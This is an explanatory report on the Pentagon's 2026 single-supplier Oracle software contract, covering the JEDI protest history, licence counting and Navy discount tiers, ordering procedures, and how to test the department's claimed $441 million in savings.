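In 2018 the Pentagon invited offers for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years, and planned to choose one company. Oracle challenged that plan at GAO, which also handles disputes over federal contracts. PubKGroup's *DoD’s Single-Award Approach for JEDI Cloud Procurement Violated No Regulation or Policy* summarises the arguments and the decision.

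Oracle argued that the law required the Pentagon to use several suppliers for JEDI. The Pentagon had justified using only one on the ground that the contract would set fixed prices for specific tasks. Oracle replied that JEDI could not meet this condition because the Pentagon had not identified all the tasks. Oracle also objected to some of the technical requirements and said that two officials had conflicts of interest because they had worked with Amazon Web Services, a rival bidder.

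GAO rejected the complaint in November 2018. It found that the Pentagon could use fixed-price catalogues without listing every future task, and that Oracle's reading of the law would prevent agencies from awarding or changing many single-supplier contracts. It also accepted the department's argument that using several suppliers would mean connecting parts of different companies' clouds, which would be much less secure than using one. GAO concluded that the department had good reasons for its requirements, whatever part the two officials with alleged conflicts of interest had played.

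Oracle then sued and lost, though it won an important legal point. In July 2019 the Court of Federal Claims found that the Pentagon had misused the fixed-price ground, because JEDI would later add services whose prices the contract had not yet set. But the court decided that this mistake had not harmed Oracle's chances, because Oracle could not meet one of the entry requirements, to have three existing data centres at least 150 miles apart offering services with a federal security authorisation.

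An appeals court upheld the result in September 2020. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Oracle's case that October. In December 2022 the department gave the replacement contract to four companies, including Oracle.

JEDI and the 2026 contract both raise the question of whether one company should receive all the orders under a large, long-term Pentagon contract. Several companies could provide JEDI's cloud services, and the Pentagon held a competition among them. The Pentagon awarded the 2026 contract without competition, but the main products it covers belong to Oracle, so a second supplier could only resell them.

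Oracle's argument about prices would still have been relevant if the Navy had relied on the fixed-price ground in 2026, because Oracle has said that buyers will define prices order by order. That sounds much like the problem the court found with JEDI. The 2019 shortcut means the Navy does not have to rely on that ground. The shortcut would not have helped the Pentagon with JEDI, even if it had existed in 2018, because it applies only to contracts that an agency awards without competition.

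Oracle's acceptance of this single-supplier contract only partly conflicts with its 2018 objection to another, which would have shut out companies able to do the same work. That objection has little force for renewing support on Oracle databases, but it does apply to consulting and to new systems that could run on a rival's software.

### How resellers competed for Oracle orders

A small Air Force purchase in February 2026 shows how limited competition for Oracle software could be. An office at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio needed to renew Oracle database software and support. According to HigherGov's *Synopsis of Contract Award for Oracle Software License Renewals* (2026), the office decided that only Oracle's products would do. Its market research indicated that other companies' products did not meet the need and could not be modified to do so.

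The office then asked for offers from companies with contracts under SEWP, a NASA purchasing programme that other federal agencies can use to buy computer equipment and software. DLT won the order at a fixed price of $432,532.81.

Resellers could therefore compete on the price of the same product, but no other database maker could win. The synopsis does not give the number of offers or the losing prices, so readers cannot tell from this order how much the competition saved.

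Under SEWP, the office also had to justify asking for a particular brand, because an agency that limits competition among SEWP's many contract holders has to explain why. The new contract has only one holder, so the office no longer has to give that explanation. This removes some paperwork and probably changes little for a routine renewal, but when the office wants a new system, officials have one less occasion to ask whether it really needs Oracle.

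### Buying directly or through a reseller

By buying directly, the Pentagon no longer has to pay a reseller's margin, but it gives up whatever savings it made when resellers competed. Both effects concern that margin, because a reseller pays Oracle for the software and cannot sell below that cost for long.

Buying directly from Oracle instead of through a reseller saves the Pentagon money only if Oracle passes on some of the reseller's margin. As a hypothetical example, suppose Oracle charges a reseller $95 for a licence and competition brings the reseller's price down to $100. If Oracle sells directly to the Pentagon for $97, the government saves $3 and Oracle earns $2 more, before its own selling costs. If Oracle charges $100, the government saves nothing and Oracle keeps the whole $5 margin.

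If offices order up to the five-year ceiling, each percentage point of the price is still worth about $33 million. But the other $95 in the example matters far more, and Oracle controls that part whether it sells directly or through a reseller. The Pentagon's success therefore depends mainly on the discount it negotiated with Oracle.

Negotiating directly with Oracle could help the Pentagon, because Oracle sets both the price and the licence terms. Disputes about those terms may also be easier to settle when Oracle has signed the contract itself. However, the Pentagon loses the competing quotes that gave officials at least a rough check on what they were paying.

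The law only partly makes up for the lack of competition. It requires the Secretary of Defense to regulate how the department negotiates prices for supplies it buys without competition, but those regulations do not apply when the price is based on an established catalogue or market price for commercial products sold in large quantities to the public. Oracle publishes a price list and sells widely, so much of its software could fall under the exemption.

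Resellers also prepare quotes, track renewal dates and handle orders. Some of that work will now pass to Oracle or to government staff, and its cost should count against any saving from removing the resellers' margin. Resellers stand to lose business as offices move to the joint contract, although DLT keeps the Navy's agreement until May 2028.

The Pentagon could have combined its purchases without buying directly from Oracle. Two months earlier, it had combined its Microsoft software purchases in one agreement with a reseller, Dell. If Oracle had consented to the licence terms, the Navy could have asked Oracle's resellers to compete for a similar agreement. This would have kept some price competition and made it harder to argue that there was only one source, but the winning reseller would still have charged a margin. The award notice does not include the Navy's reason for buying directly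 from Oracle.

Like the decision to combine purchases, the direct award is easier to defend for renewals than for new systems, because competition between resellers could affect only a limited part of a renewal's price. The award is also hard to defend for consulting, which other companies could do for less. An office that needs consulting or a new system should ask for competing offers before ordering from Oracle.

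## How an order is priced and placed

An office that buys from Oracle has no rival offers to compare, so it has to judge the price itself. The bill depends on how many licences the software needs, the list price of each, the discount, and how long the office pays for support. The discounts in the new contract do not appear to be public. The calculations below use the terms of the Navy's 2023 agreement with DLT, the best-documented precedent, though the new contract's terms may be better or worse.

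### What Oracle counts

Oracle measures use of its database in two main ways, one of which is by processor. The customer adds up the cores (the parts of a chip that carry out instructions) in every server where it has installed the database, multiplies the total by a "core factor", and rounds up to a whole number of licences. Oracle's *Processor Core Factor Table* sets the factor at 0.5 for current Intel and AMD server chips and at 1.0 for IBM's Power chips. A server with 64 Intel cores needs 32 licences, and an IBM Power server with 64 cores needs 64.

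The other measure is the "named user", which can be a person or a machine. According to Oracle's *Database Licensing* (2019), a sensor that connects to the database on its own needs a licence. For a barcode scanner, the customer licenses the person who operates it. For Enterprise Edition, the full version of the database, the customer must license at least 25 named users for each processor licence the server would otherwise need.

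Enterprise Edition has a list price of $47,500 per processor or $950 per named user, according to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that sells advice on negotiating with software suppliers. Processor licences are therefore cheaper above 50 users per processor, or 1,600 users for the 64-core Intel server. The minimum of 800 users for that server costs $760,000 at list, half the $1.52 million price of the processor licences.

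The choice of edition can affect the price more than the choice of measure. Standard Edition 2, a more limited version, has a list price of $17,500 for each occupied processor socket, however many cores the chip has. Two sockets cost $35,000, or more if a processor package contains several chips. Oracle allows this edition only on servers with no more than two sockets and limits each database to 16 processing threads at a time, so it would not suit a large personnel system. But an office that orders Enterprise Edition for a small system could pay many times what it needs to, even after a large discount.

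Virtual machines, which divide a physical server into several simulated ones, make the count harder. Oracle Licensing Experts' *Oracle Processor Factor Calculator* warns that with VMware, a widely used program for running virtual machines, every core in a group of linked servers may count, whichever ones the database uses. An office that puts a database on a virtual machine with eight Intel cores might expect to need four licences, at $190,000 before any discount. If the machine belongs to a group of eight 64-core servers and Oracle counts them all, the office needs 256 licences, at $12.16 million. The office should agree with Oracle in writing which cores count before it installs anything.

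Oracle prices business applications by other units. Its *Price List Detail with Part Numbers for United States Public Sector* (2026) lists payroll software at $225 per employee, purchasing software at $4,595 per user, and software for expense claims at $6 per expense report. An office that orders these has to forecast its staff and workload as well as its servers.

### From list price to yearly bill

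The Department of the Navy's catalogue takes 69.66% off orders worth up to $3.6 million at list prices and 79.66% off larger ones. These discounts apply to Oracle's database, its middleware and most of its business applications. The Navy measures an order's size by adding the list prices of the licences and the first year's support.

A year's support costs 22% of the discounted licence price. For the 64-core Intel server, the lower discount cuts the licence price from $1.52 million to $461,168. The first year's support adds $101,457, for a total of $562,625. Each later year costs another $101,457 if the fee stays the same.

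After five years, the office has paid $507,285 for support, more than it paid for the licences. Annual support costs 22% of the licence price, so five years of it add up to 110%. A better discount on the licences therefore lowers every support bill too, and each dollar off saves $2.10 in total over five years. Redress Compliance's *Oracle Database price list 2026, every line with the support number* has the same figure.

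Add-ons increase the bill quickly because customers usually license them for as many processors as the database itself. At list price, encryption costs $15,000 per processor, the diagnostic pack $7,500, and the tuning pack $5,000. Together they raise the price per processor by 58%, from $47,500 to $75,000.

Other products in the catalogue have smaller discounts. The Navy gets 27.66% off support for Oracle's Linux operating system and between 48.66% and 58.66% off MySQL, another database that Oracle owns. The discount on Oracle's cloud starts at 5% for orders of $100,000 and reaches 25% at $10 million. A headline figure of "70% off" is therefore a poor guide to the price of an order that mixes databases and cloud services.

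### What offices save by ordering together

Suppose three Navy offices each want software with a list price of $1.5 million, including the first year's support. If they order separately, each gets the lower discount and pays $455,100. If they combine their orders, the total list price of $4.5 million qualifies them for the higher discount, and they pay a third less.

| | Three separate orders | One joint order |
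|---|---|---|
| List price, with first year's support | $4,500,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Discount | 69.66% | 79.66% |
| Price paid at the start | $1,365,300 | $915,300 |
| Four more years of support | $984,807 | $660,216 |
| Total over five years | $2,350,107 | $1,575,516 |

Five years of support raises the price of one of the separate orders from $455,100 to $783,369. It also raises the amount the three offices save by ordering together from $450,000 to about $775,000.

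These figures assume that the higher discount applies to the whole order. The Navy's guide does not state this, but its table lists one discount for each transaction size, which suggests it. The Navy's technology magazine, CHIPS, described the 2013 agreement similarly, reporting that single orders above $1 million qualified for the larger discount (*DON's Software Licensing Office Leverages Volume Buying Power to Save Millions*, 2014). If the higher rate applied only to the part above $3.6 million, the joint order would cost $1,275,300 and the initial saving would be just $90,000. Offices planning a joint order should ask for a quote that shows how the discount applies.

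Because the discount applies to the whole order, an office can sometimes pay less by ordering more. An office that orders exactly $3.6 million of software at list price pays $1,092,240, but if it orders slightly more, it pays about $732,000. Any office that needs between roughly $2.4 million and $3.6 million of software could therefore lower both its bill and its yearly support cost by adding software it does not want. It can also pass the threshold by ordering with another office, which avoids buying unneeded software.

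The Navy's procedures allow joint orders. A single purchasing office in Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania, places most catalogue orders, and one order can draw on several budgets as long as each line has only one source of money. But each office sends in its own request, so somebody has to notice when several offices want Oracle software at about the same time. The early buyers may also have to wait for the others.

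The Pentagon now wants more purchases of this kind. The Department of War's July 2026 instruction on buying technology requires the group that runs the Enterprise Software Initiative to ensure that the services and agencies hold "aggregate buying events", in which they combine their demand.

### When unlimited use is worth paying for

A customer that expects to install many more copies may do better with an unlimited licence agreement. At the Navy's higher discount, a processor licence for Enterprise Edition costs $9,661.50, or $20,289 with five years of support. If an unlimited agreement, with support included, cost $10 million more than the customer would otherwise pay for its existing software, it would break even once the customer added about 493 processor licences, enough for 15 of the 64-core Intel servers.

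If the agreement includes the encryption, diagnostic and tuning add-ons and the customer needs them, it breaks even at about 312 licences. The actual break-even point would be somewhat higher in both cases, because copies installed late in the term need fewer years of support.

Unlimited use also suits an organisation as spread out as the Navy, because nobody has to buy another licence each time a system grows. But the customer pays the fee even if its systems don't grow, and the agreement covers only the named products.

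When such an agreement ends, the customer normally declares how many copies it has installed and keeps the right to use that number. If it overlooks a server, it may later have to buy licences it could have kept at no extra charge. Backup machines, test systems and computers rarely connected to the main network are easy to miss.

Virtual machines can cause a larger error because this final count and a later audit may include different servers. Oracle uses the same core factors for both, according to Oracle Licensing Experts. But if the customer in the earlier example declares four licences and an auditor later counts all eight servers, the customer is 252 licences short. Oracle and the customer therefore need to agree on which cores count before the customer declares its licences.

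The Navy records each request for an unlimited product, which should give it a good starting point when its agreement ends in May 2028. But the records may not match what is installed, because an office may ask for 20 licences and use 12, or install more than it asked for. The Navy will need to check the records against its servers before the agreement ends, while it can still add missing copies.

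The final count may have to include older copies as well as new ones. An attachment to the agreement lists "converted and replaced" licences for the unlimited products, which suggests that the Navy exchanged earlier licences for rights under the new deal. If so, it could not add its old licences to the total at the end.

### Why the discount has hardly changed

The Navy's main discounts were almost the same in 2013 and 2023. In July 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced a 75% discount on Oracle's database and related software. The offer was open to all federal agencies through November 2025, so it may no longer apply in late 2026.

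| | Discount on smaller orders | Discount on larger orders | Price of an Enterprise Edition processor licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, 2013 | 70% | 80% | $14,250 or $9,500 |
| Navy, 2023 | 69.66% | 79.66% | $14,412 or $9,662 |
| GSA, 2025 | 75% | 75% | $11,875 |

The small drop in the Navy's discounts between 2013 and 2023 may reflect a fee rather than a change in Oracle's terms. Every software discount in the 2023 catalogue, including the much smaller ones, ends in .66, which is 0.34 points short of a whole number. The difference could be a fee for using SEWP, the NASA purchasing programme through which the Navy set up the agreement.

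The threshold for the higher discount may not have changed either. It was $1 million in 2013 and $3.6 million at list prices in 2023, but the Navy's guide also gives the 2023 threshold as $1 million after the discount.

Oracle's list prices have also stayed the same. The price lists in Oracle (2009), Oracle (2015) and Oracle (2024) all give $47,500 per processor and $950 per named user for Enterprise Edition. Redress Compliance's *Oracle Price List 2026 Key Changes and Analysis* found no change in the September 2026 price list.

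This is partly good for the government. Most other prices rose over those years, so a Navy office paid less in real terms for the same licence in 2023 than in 2013. Oracle did not raise the catalogue price, even though so many military systems depend on its database.

The figures also suggest that a larger buyer does not automatically get a better price. GSA said it based its prices on the whole government's purchasing volume, yet its discount falls between the Navy's two rates. At GSA's discount, a small Navy order would have cost about 18% less and a large one 23% more. Oracle seems to have a fairly settled range of discounts for big public customers, and the size of the order appears to matter more than the size of the organisation.

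Combining purchases lowered prices in 2013. CHIPS described the 70% discount as an additional 18% off the prices then available through the Enterprise Software Initiative, so one military department buying for itself got better terms than the Pentagon-wide programme had. The Navy's 2023 agreement kept those terms but did not improve on them.

Navy offices will pay more under the new contract than under their own agreement if Enterprise Edition costs more than $9,662 per processor on a large order, or more than $14,412 on a small one. If the prices are about the same, the contract will mainly benefit offices that previously had no large agreement.

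Oracle may be more flexible when a customer moves to its cloud. Under the GSA deal, each dollar an agency spent on eligible cloud services took 33 cents off its bill for Oracle technology and support, and enough spending could reduce that bill to zero. At that rate, about $249,000 of eligible cloud spending would cancel the $82,067 annual support charge on one of the $1.5 million orders above. The discount saves money for agencies that already want Oracle's cloud, but it gives others a reason to become more dependent on Oracle.

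### Placing an order under the Navy's agreement

An office first works out which product it needs, which system it will run on, and the number of cores or users. The Navy tells offices to check the quantities of unlimited products with DLT or Oracle, and to ask DLT for a quote on anything in the catalogue. Both companies know the licensing rules well, but they also earn more from a larger catalogue order, so an office should make its own estimate before calling them.

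The office then looks for licences the Pentagon already owns, which it must use first. If it still needs a new catalogue product, it researches alternatives and records the results in a memo. It must also justify asking for Oracle by name, unless it has held a competition and found Oracle to be the best value.

Support renewals need no such memo, which saves work on systems that nobody plans to replace. But an office can also renew year after year without asking whether another product has become a better choice. The best time to ask is well before the renewal date, since moving a large database can take more than a year.

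For an unlimited product, the programme manager approves the request first, then the command's senior information officer or a deputy does. The person who makes the request can't also approve it as programme manager. The Navy's licensing team then checks the request, normally within seven days. If a request sits with either approver for 14 days, the team contacts that person and may delete the request if there is no reply after another week.

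Navy offices also need approval for the spending. An extra copy of an unlimited product costs the office nothing, but the form must still show its list price, which is $57,950 for an Enterprise Edition processor licence with a year of support. This is sensible because it reminds everyone that the software has a cost, even though the list price is well above what the Navy would pay. Requests of $500,000 or more go to the Navy's deputy chief information officer. Nine licences, which cover only 18 Intel cores, reach that level. Marine Corps offices do not have to submit the form for unlimited products.

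The Navy and Marine Corps pay for the unlimited products centrally, while individual offices buy catalogue products from their own budgets. Contracting staff can start work on an order before the spending approval arrives, but they cannot commit money without it. An error in the accounting codes can also delay the order.

To place a catalogue order, the office sends the Mechanicsburg purchasing office:

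- the funding document
- a firm quote from DLT
- the spending approval, if the order needs one
- the government's own cost estimate
- the research memo, for new software
- the previous order number, for a renewal
- a form for routing the invoice

The purchasing office issues the order, DLT processes it, and the office downloads the software and accepts the invoice. For very small purchases, the office skips Mechanicsburg and pays DLT directly with a government purchase card.

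The last step is to record where the software is used. For unlimited products, DLT's online system keeps each approved request with an Oracle number that identifies the customer for support. When an office retires a system, it opens the original request and enters a negative quantity. The licences then go back to a central Navy account.

### What changes under the joint contract

Under the new contract, offices deal with Oracle instead of a reseller. Oracle has set up an online portal for orders, and its staff direct each request to the right team. Oracle promises to help offices move to the new contract, but its public material lists no prices.

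It is less clear who will sign the orders. NIWC Pacific's December 2025 notice allowed all the eligible organisations to place them. Another agreement in the same programme, for Splunk's data-analysis software, lets local contracting offices issue their own orders, according to DOW ESI's *Splunk ESI Ordering Guide* (2026). Purchase-card holders and authorised contractors can also buy under that agreement.

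If Oracle orders work the same way, an Army office will not have to send its request through a Navy purchasing office, which should save time. But local ordering makes it harder to combine purchases. If the new contract, like the Navy's, gives larger orders a better discount, dozens of offices ordering separately could each pay the higher price.

With one discount for every order, a small office would pay the same price per licence as the Air Force. The July instruction sets a goal of "singular and equitable pricing" across the department, and Oracle may have agreed to it. If Oracle did not, the Pentagon needs someone to watch incoming requests and combine them. Oracle's staff will see those requests first, but they have no financial reason to suggest a cheaper joint order.

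The Splunk guide also encourages buyers to ask for an extra discount on individual orders and lets them seek better terms. Oracle's customers should ask for the same, though they will have less bargaining power because the new Oracle contract has only one seller. Splunk's buyers can get quotes from the ten authorised dealers listed in the guide.

The Pentagon will also need its own record of what offices install, because Oracle's sales records do not show whether an office uses the software. The July instruction calls for automated tools that find software on the department's computers. These tools would help with audits and renewals if they reach the isolated and classified networks where some of the software runs.

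### Common and costly mistakes

An office can easily install more than its licences cover. According to Redress Compliance, customers and Oracle rarely disagree about the core factor itself, but do disagree about which servers it applies to. An administrator who moves a virtual machine or copies a database to another server may not realise that this requires more licences. Oracle also requires licences for test systems.

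An unlimited agreement removes much of this risk, but only for the products it names. The Navy can install the main database freely, but it has central support for just 202 processor licences of Real Application Clusters, an add-on that lets several servers share one database. The add-on's list price is $23,000 per processor. An office that assumes the unlimited agreement covers everything connected with the database could run up a large bill.

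Unused licences are a less noticeable problem, because the customer keeps paying for their support. At the Navy's lower discount, support for 100 unused Enterprise Edition processor licences costs $317,053 a year. Where headquarters pays, the office with the unused software may not know the cost. It should still report the licences before the next renewal, though Redress Compliance warns that Oracle recalculates the price of the remaining support when a customer drops some of it.

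Offices also buy software that another part of the organisation already owns. Better records would help, but an office can use a spare licence only if it has the right to. Many of the Navy's older database licences are for "DON Licensed Users" (DON is the Department of the Navy), so an Army office may not be able to take them over. The new contract could allow licences bought in future to be transferred across the Pentagon. For older licences, officials would have to check the original terms or persuade Oracle to change them.

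### Orders since July 2026

Neither Oracle nor the Pentagon appears to have announced an order under the contract by early December 2026. Offices may have placed some without publicity, particularly small renewals.

In February 2026, the Air Force gave Oracle an $88 million task order for cloud services under its Cloud One programme, according to Oracle (2026). The order does not count towards the joint contract's ceiling because the Pentagon signed that contract five months later.

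Orders under the joint contract should eventually appear in the government's procurement database. The Splunk guide tells contracting officers to enter the number of the main agreement when they report an order there. If Oracle's buyers do the same, outsiders will be able to add up the orders. To judge the prices, they will also need to know the products and quantities in each order.

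## How to check the claimed $441 million in savings

The Pentagon's main financial argument for the contract is the Department of War's projection, announced in July, of "at least $441 million" in savings over the contract's "lifecycle". The department did not state its baseline, meaning what it would have spent without the deal, or explain how it calculated the savings. The Next Web's *Oracle wins Pentagon software deal worth up to $7bn* pointed out both omissions.

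The $441 million is a forecast. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, spoke as if the savings had already begun ("we are driving at least $441 million in taxpayer savings"), but no office had yet placed an order. Despite her "at least", the total could be lower, because the savings depend on what offices buy.

The department did not define "lifecycle" either. Collins took it to mean the full ten years, which is probably right, since the release consistently describes the deal as lasting up to ten years. Breaking Defense rounded the $441 million up to about half a billion dollars, 13% more than the department claimed.

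### What the figure is as a percentage

The claimed savings of $441 million are 6.3% of the contract's $6.99 billion ceiling. Comparing them with what the Pentagon would otherwise have spent is slightly more accurate. If it spends the full $6.99 billion and saves $441 million, it would have spent $7.431 billion without the deal, so it saves 5.9%. The savings average about $44 million a year over ten years.

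Both percentages are based on the assumption that the government will use its option for a second five years and that offices will order up to the ceiling. If the savings come from lower prices, smaller orders will produce smaller savings.

| Total orders | Savings at 6.3% of orders | Rate needed to save $441 million |
|---|---|---|
| $6.99 billion (the full ceiling) | $441 million | 6.3% |
| $3.311 billion (first five years only, at the ceiling) | $209 million | 13.3% |
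| $2 billion | $126 million | 22.1% |

So if the government does not take up the option, the Pentagon could save less than half of the $441 million it announced, even with very heavy use in the first five years. It would save the full amount in those five years only if it had expected most of the savings early, and it has not published a yearly breakdown.

According to The Next Web, though, the department expects the savings to come from cutting duplicate licences and watching purchases more closely, so lower prices may not be the main source. Low orders could then be a good sign, because offices would order less if they stopped paying for support they don't need.

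At the Navy's lower discount, a year's support for one Enterprise Edition processor licence costs about $3,170. To save $44 million a year by cancelling support, the Pentagon would have to drop it for roughly 13,900 such licences at the start of the contract and do without it for ten years.

### Four possible baselines

The Pentagon could have compared the contract's prices with Oracle's list prices, which few large customers pay, or with the schedule prices that GSA has negotiated for all federal agencies. It could also have used the prices its own offices last paid, or a forecast of what they would have spent without the deal.

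An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Last year an office bought 80 licences at $250 each. This year it buys 100 under a new contract at $240 each, for a total of $24,000. The list price is $1,000 and the GSA price is $400. Before the contract, the office had expected to buy 120 licences this year at $260 each.

| Baseline | Cost on that baseline | Savings from paying $24,000 |
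|---|---|---|
| List price | $100,000 | $76,000 (76%) |
| GSA price | $40,000 | $16,000 (40%) |
| Price last paid | $25,000 | $1,000 (4%) |
| Forecast spending | $31,200 | $7,200 (23%) |

The office could honestly report any of these figures, even though it is spending $4,000 more than it did last year.

Comparing the new price with the last price paid is the best way to test whether the contract lowered prices. Comparing spending with a forecast can also capture the benefit of buying less, but forecasts are easy to inflate. In the example, $5,200 of the $7,200 saving comes from buying 20 fewer licences than planned. If the office would have cut its order anyway, that $5,200 is not a saving from the contract.

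The Enterprise Software Initiative has traditionally used GSA prices as its baseline. In an undated profile, DoD ESI, as the programme was then known, reported avoiding more than $6 billion in costs compared with GSA schedule prices. The programme's discounts still start from those prices, according to *DOW ESI*, a page from the reseller DLT.

Although the Navy negotiated this contract directly with Oracle, it may therefore also have used GSA prices to calculate the $441 million. If it did, the figure could include discounts that the Navy and the Air Force already had under their own agreements, and the Pentagon would be counting those savings again.

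Baselines can also vary widely even when everyone agrees on what to measure. GAO's *Defense Reform* (2020) reports that the Air Force gave the Pentagon two estimates of how many staff manage its civilian workforce. Using the second estimate would have lowered the calculated cost by about $1.1 billion a year, more than half of the Air Force's total for that work.

### Money saved and costs avoided

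An organisation saves money when it spends less than before, and avoids a cost when it spends less than it otherwise would have, even if its total bill rises. Avoiding a cost is a real benefit if the organisation would have paid it, but it does not free any money in the current budget.

The Air Force's 2022 Oracle agreement shows how large these claims can become. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center projected more than $370 million in avoided costs on a $420 million contract, including over $41 million from covering organizations the previous agreement had excluded. It said the total could pass $1.5 billion "depending on usage".

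The claimed $1.5 billion in savings is more than three times the value of the contract, so it can hardly mean that the Air Force will spend that much less. The figure most likely comes from the agreement's unlimited licences. Each time an office installs another copy, the Air Force can count as savings the price of a licence it did not have to buy.

The result depends on the price used. A thousand extra processor licences for Enterprise Edition would count as $47.5 million in avoided cost at list price, or about $9.7 million at the Navy's higher discount. If the offices would not have bought the software otherwise, they would avoid no cost. The calculated savings also grow with every copy, including copies that nobody needs.

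Federal guidance accepts avoided cost as a measure, with conditions. The Government-wide Category Management PMO's *Government-wide Category Management Key Performance Indicators* (2018) is the rulebook for a programme that coordinates federal purchases of common goods. It calls for "robust and realistic" baselines and auditable reports. Agencies may count only benefits that result directly from the programme's work.

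The Pentagon describes the $441 million as savings and does not mention avoided costs. But without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether the Pentagon's budget for Oracle software will fall.

### Claims for similar deals

| Agreement | Value | Claimed benefit | Benefit as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, whole Pentagon, 2026 | Up to $6.99 billion over ten years | At least $441 million in savings | 6.3% |
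| Microsoft, whole Pentagon, 2026 | $9.69 billion over five years | $422 million a year in savings | 22% |
| Oracle, Air Force, 2022 | $420 million over five years | More than $370 million in avoided costs | 88% |
| Oracle, Navy, 2013 | Not in the announcement | More than $60 million in savings | Unknown |

Davies gave the Microsoft figure in May 2026 and expected it to grow as older contracts moved into the new agreement, according to GovCIO Media & Research. At the same rate, the Oracle contract would save about $1.5 billion.

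There are good reasons to expect smaller savings from Oracle. Duplicate Microsoft licences were a clear source of waste, and the Pentagon chose Dell after a competitive evaluation. The Navy and the Air Force had probably already made the easiest savings on Oracle through their own agreements. But the gap could also come from different baselines, since neither announcement explains how officials calculated the savings.

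In 2013 the Department of the Navy expected to save $60 million over the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, or about $12 million a year. That was for one military department, so the 2026 figure of $44 million a year for the whole Pentagon is not obviously too high or too low.

### Is 6% a poor discount?

The consultancy Redress Compliance criticizes the figure most harshly, in *Six percent is the discount Oracle pays* (2026). It argues that a mid-sized company gets 6% off for renewing with Oracle for three years, without negotiating very hard. It also states that the Pentagon measured its savings against Oracle's list prices. The article advertises the consultancy's own price-comparison tool.

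The Pentagon's release never mentions list prices, and Redress Compliance cites no source for its claim about them. Later in the same article, it describes the savings as relative to two different baselines, the price list and what separate purchases had cost.

The arithmetic also makes it unlikely that the savings were measured against list price. At the Navy's lower discount of about 70%, a $189 million order would be $441 million below list price, and $189 million is only 2.7% of the contract's ceiling. For total savings to be only $441 million, offices would have to spend nearly all the rest on items with no discount. This is possible if the Navy counted support renewals at full price, but it seems a strange way to calculate savings for a contract meant to lower software costs.

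The argument that 6% is a poor discount is harder to dismiss, but it depends on the starting price. If the baseline is what offices last paid, they get the 6% on top of their existing discounts. A Navy licence that cost $14,412 would then fall to about $13,550, which is 6% below the last price and 71.5% below the list price. A mid-sized company's 6% might start from a much higher price, and the consultancy does not publish any comparable deals.

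Redress Compliance also calls the $7 billion "contracted, budget backed demand", which is wrong because the government committed no money at signing. A customer that doesn't commit to buying a set amount usually has less leverage to negotiate a lower price. But the Pentagon did agree to use a single supplier, and Oracle had good reason to expect large orders from systems that already run on its software, so the Pentagon might reasonably have hoped for savings of more than 6%.

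Redress Compliance recommends comparing Oracle's offer with what similar customers pay. That is a better test of the price than the $441 million figure, which can show only that the Pentagon is getting a better deal than it did before. The consultancy's larger objection is that the contract deepens the Pentagon's dependence on Oracle. That objection matters most for the decision on the second five years.

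### How earlier savings claims held up

No published audit appears to have tested the savings that officials announced for the Navy's or the Air Force's Oracle agreements. The closest is *The Navy's Management of Software Licenses Needs Improvement* (2013), in which the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, audited a $700 million Navy agreement for Microsoft software. The audit checked the contract's wording against 11 areas of good practice and found unacceptable terms in two, but it did not check the savings.

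Auditors have found weaknesses in the evidence for the Pentagon's broader savings claims. In *Defense Management* (2019), GAO reported that it could not validate the savings the department had claimed from reforming its business operations. A year later, GAO examined $37 billion in savings from reforms and a review of defence agencies. It found most of the savings reflected in the department's budget documents, but the department had little information on its economic assumptions, the alternatives it had considered, or the costs of achieving the savings.

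The department had also counted some initiatives that were not clearly reforms, including one that delayed military construction projects to pay for higher priorities. If the department still builds those projects, it will pay for them later. GAO recommended a standard process for calculating and documenting savings, and the department agreed.

Agencies can keep good records of savings. GAO's *Federal Buying Power* (2020), from the same month as that audit, examined the government-wide purchasing programme and found that nearly all the savings it reviewed were accurate and well documented. Air Force officials told the auditors that they had saved money on radios by first working out which capabilities they needed, instead of just replacing the radios they had. The same approach could help with Oracle software, since an office saves far more by dropping a database it doesn't need than by getting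 another 6% off.

Savings as large as Oracle's claim are also plausible. GAO's *Government Contracting* (2025) attributes billions of dollars in savings to better management of common purchases. In GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2014), one large agency reported saving about $181 million in a single year by combining its software agreements. The Department of Energy later reviewed its Microsoft and Oracle spending and estimated that it could save 10% to 20%. The Pentagon's 6% is modest by comparison, though both figures are estimates.

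### What a proper check would need

To test the claim, the Pentagon would need to record:

- the licences each office owned and used when the contract began
- the prices offices paid before the contract and pay under it, for the same products
- the support they have dropped and the licences they have added
- the cost of running the contract and moving offices to it

With these records, officials could separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of buying more or less. In the earlier example, the office paid $10 less for each of 100 licences, which saved $1,000. But it bought 20 more licences than the year before, which would have cost $5,000 at the old price, so its bill rose by $4,000. The contract worked as intended if the office needed those 20 licences, but if they are unused, the office wasted money on them, though less than it would have at the old price.

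The same calculation applies to support. An office that cancels support for a system it has retired saves money, but it might have cancelled without the contract. The Pentagon should count that saving only if the contract helped the office find the unused licences or made it easier to drop them. It should also subtract any increase in the price of the remaining support.

The most urgent task is to record what offices paid under their earlier contracts. Offices will move to the joint contract as those agreements expire, and the old prices will be harder to find once the contracts have closed and the staff who managed them have changed jobs.

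### Whether the Pentagon has the records

The MEGABYTE Act has required agencies to keep a full inventory of their software licences since 2016. It also required them to report savings from better licence management, starting in fiscal year 2017 and for the next five years, according to FedTech (2019). That reporting period ended well before the Oracle award.

Two years after the law passed, the Pentagon inspector general's *DoD Management of Software Applications* (2018) found that none of the seven Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force commands and divisions auditors visited kept an accurate software inventory. Only one had a process for eliminating duplicate software, and it did not check whether anyone had installed or used the software. The Navy's main database listed the programs that officials had approved or rejected, but not those running on the network.

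The chief information officer at the time told the department in July 2018 that it still had not reported more than 30% of its software inventory. The DoD Inspector General warned that the Pentagon might be paying for support on software it did not need. The chief information officer did not respond to the draft report, so the report's recommendations were unresolved when it came out. The seven sites were not a statistical sample, so the findings do not show how common the problem was elsewhere.

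GAO has marked as implemented all six recommendations it made to the Pentagon in 2014 on managing software licences, mostly on evidence from 2017 and 2018. They included building an inventory, keeping it up to date and using it to cut costs. The Pentagon objected that it had no need for an inventory that listed most of its software regardless of cost. GAO wanted one that covered about 80% of licence spending.

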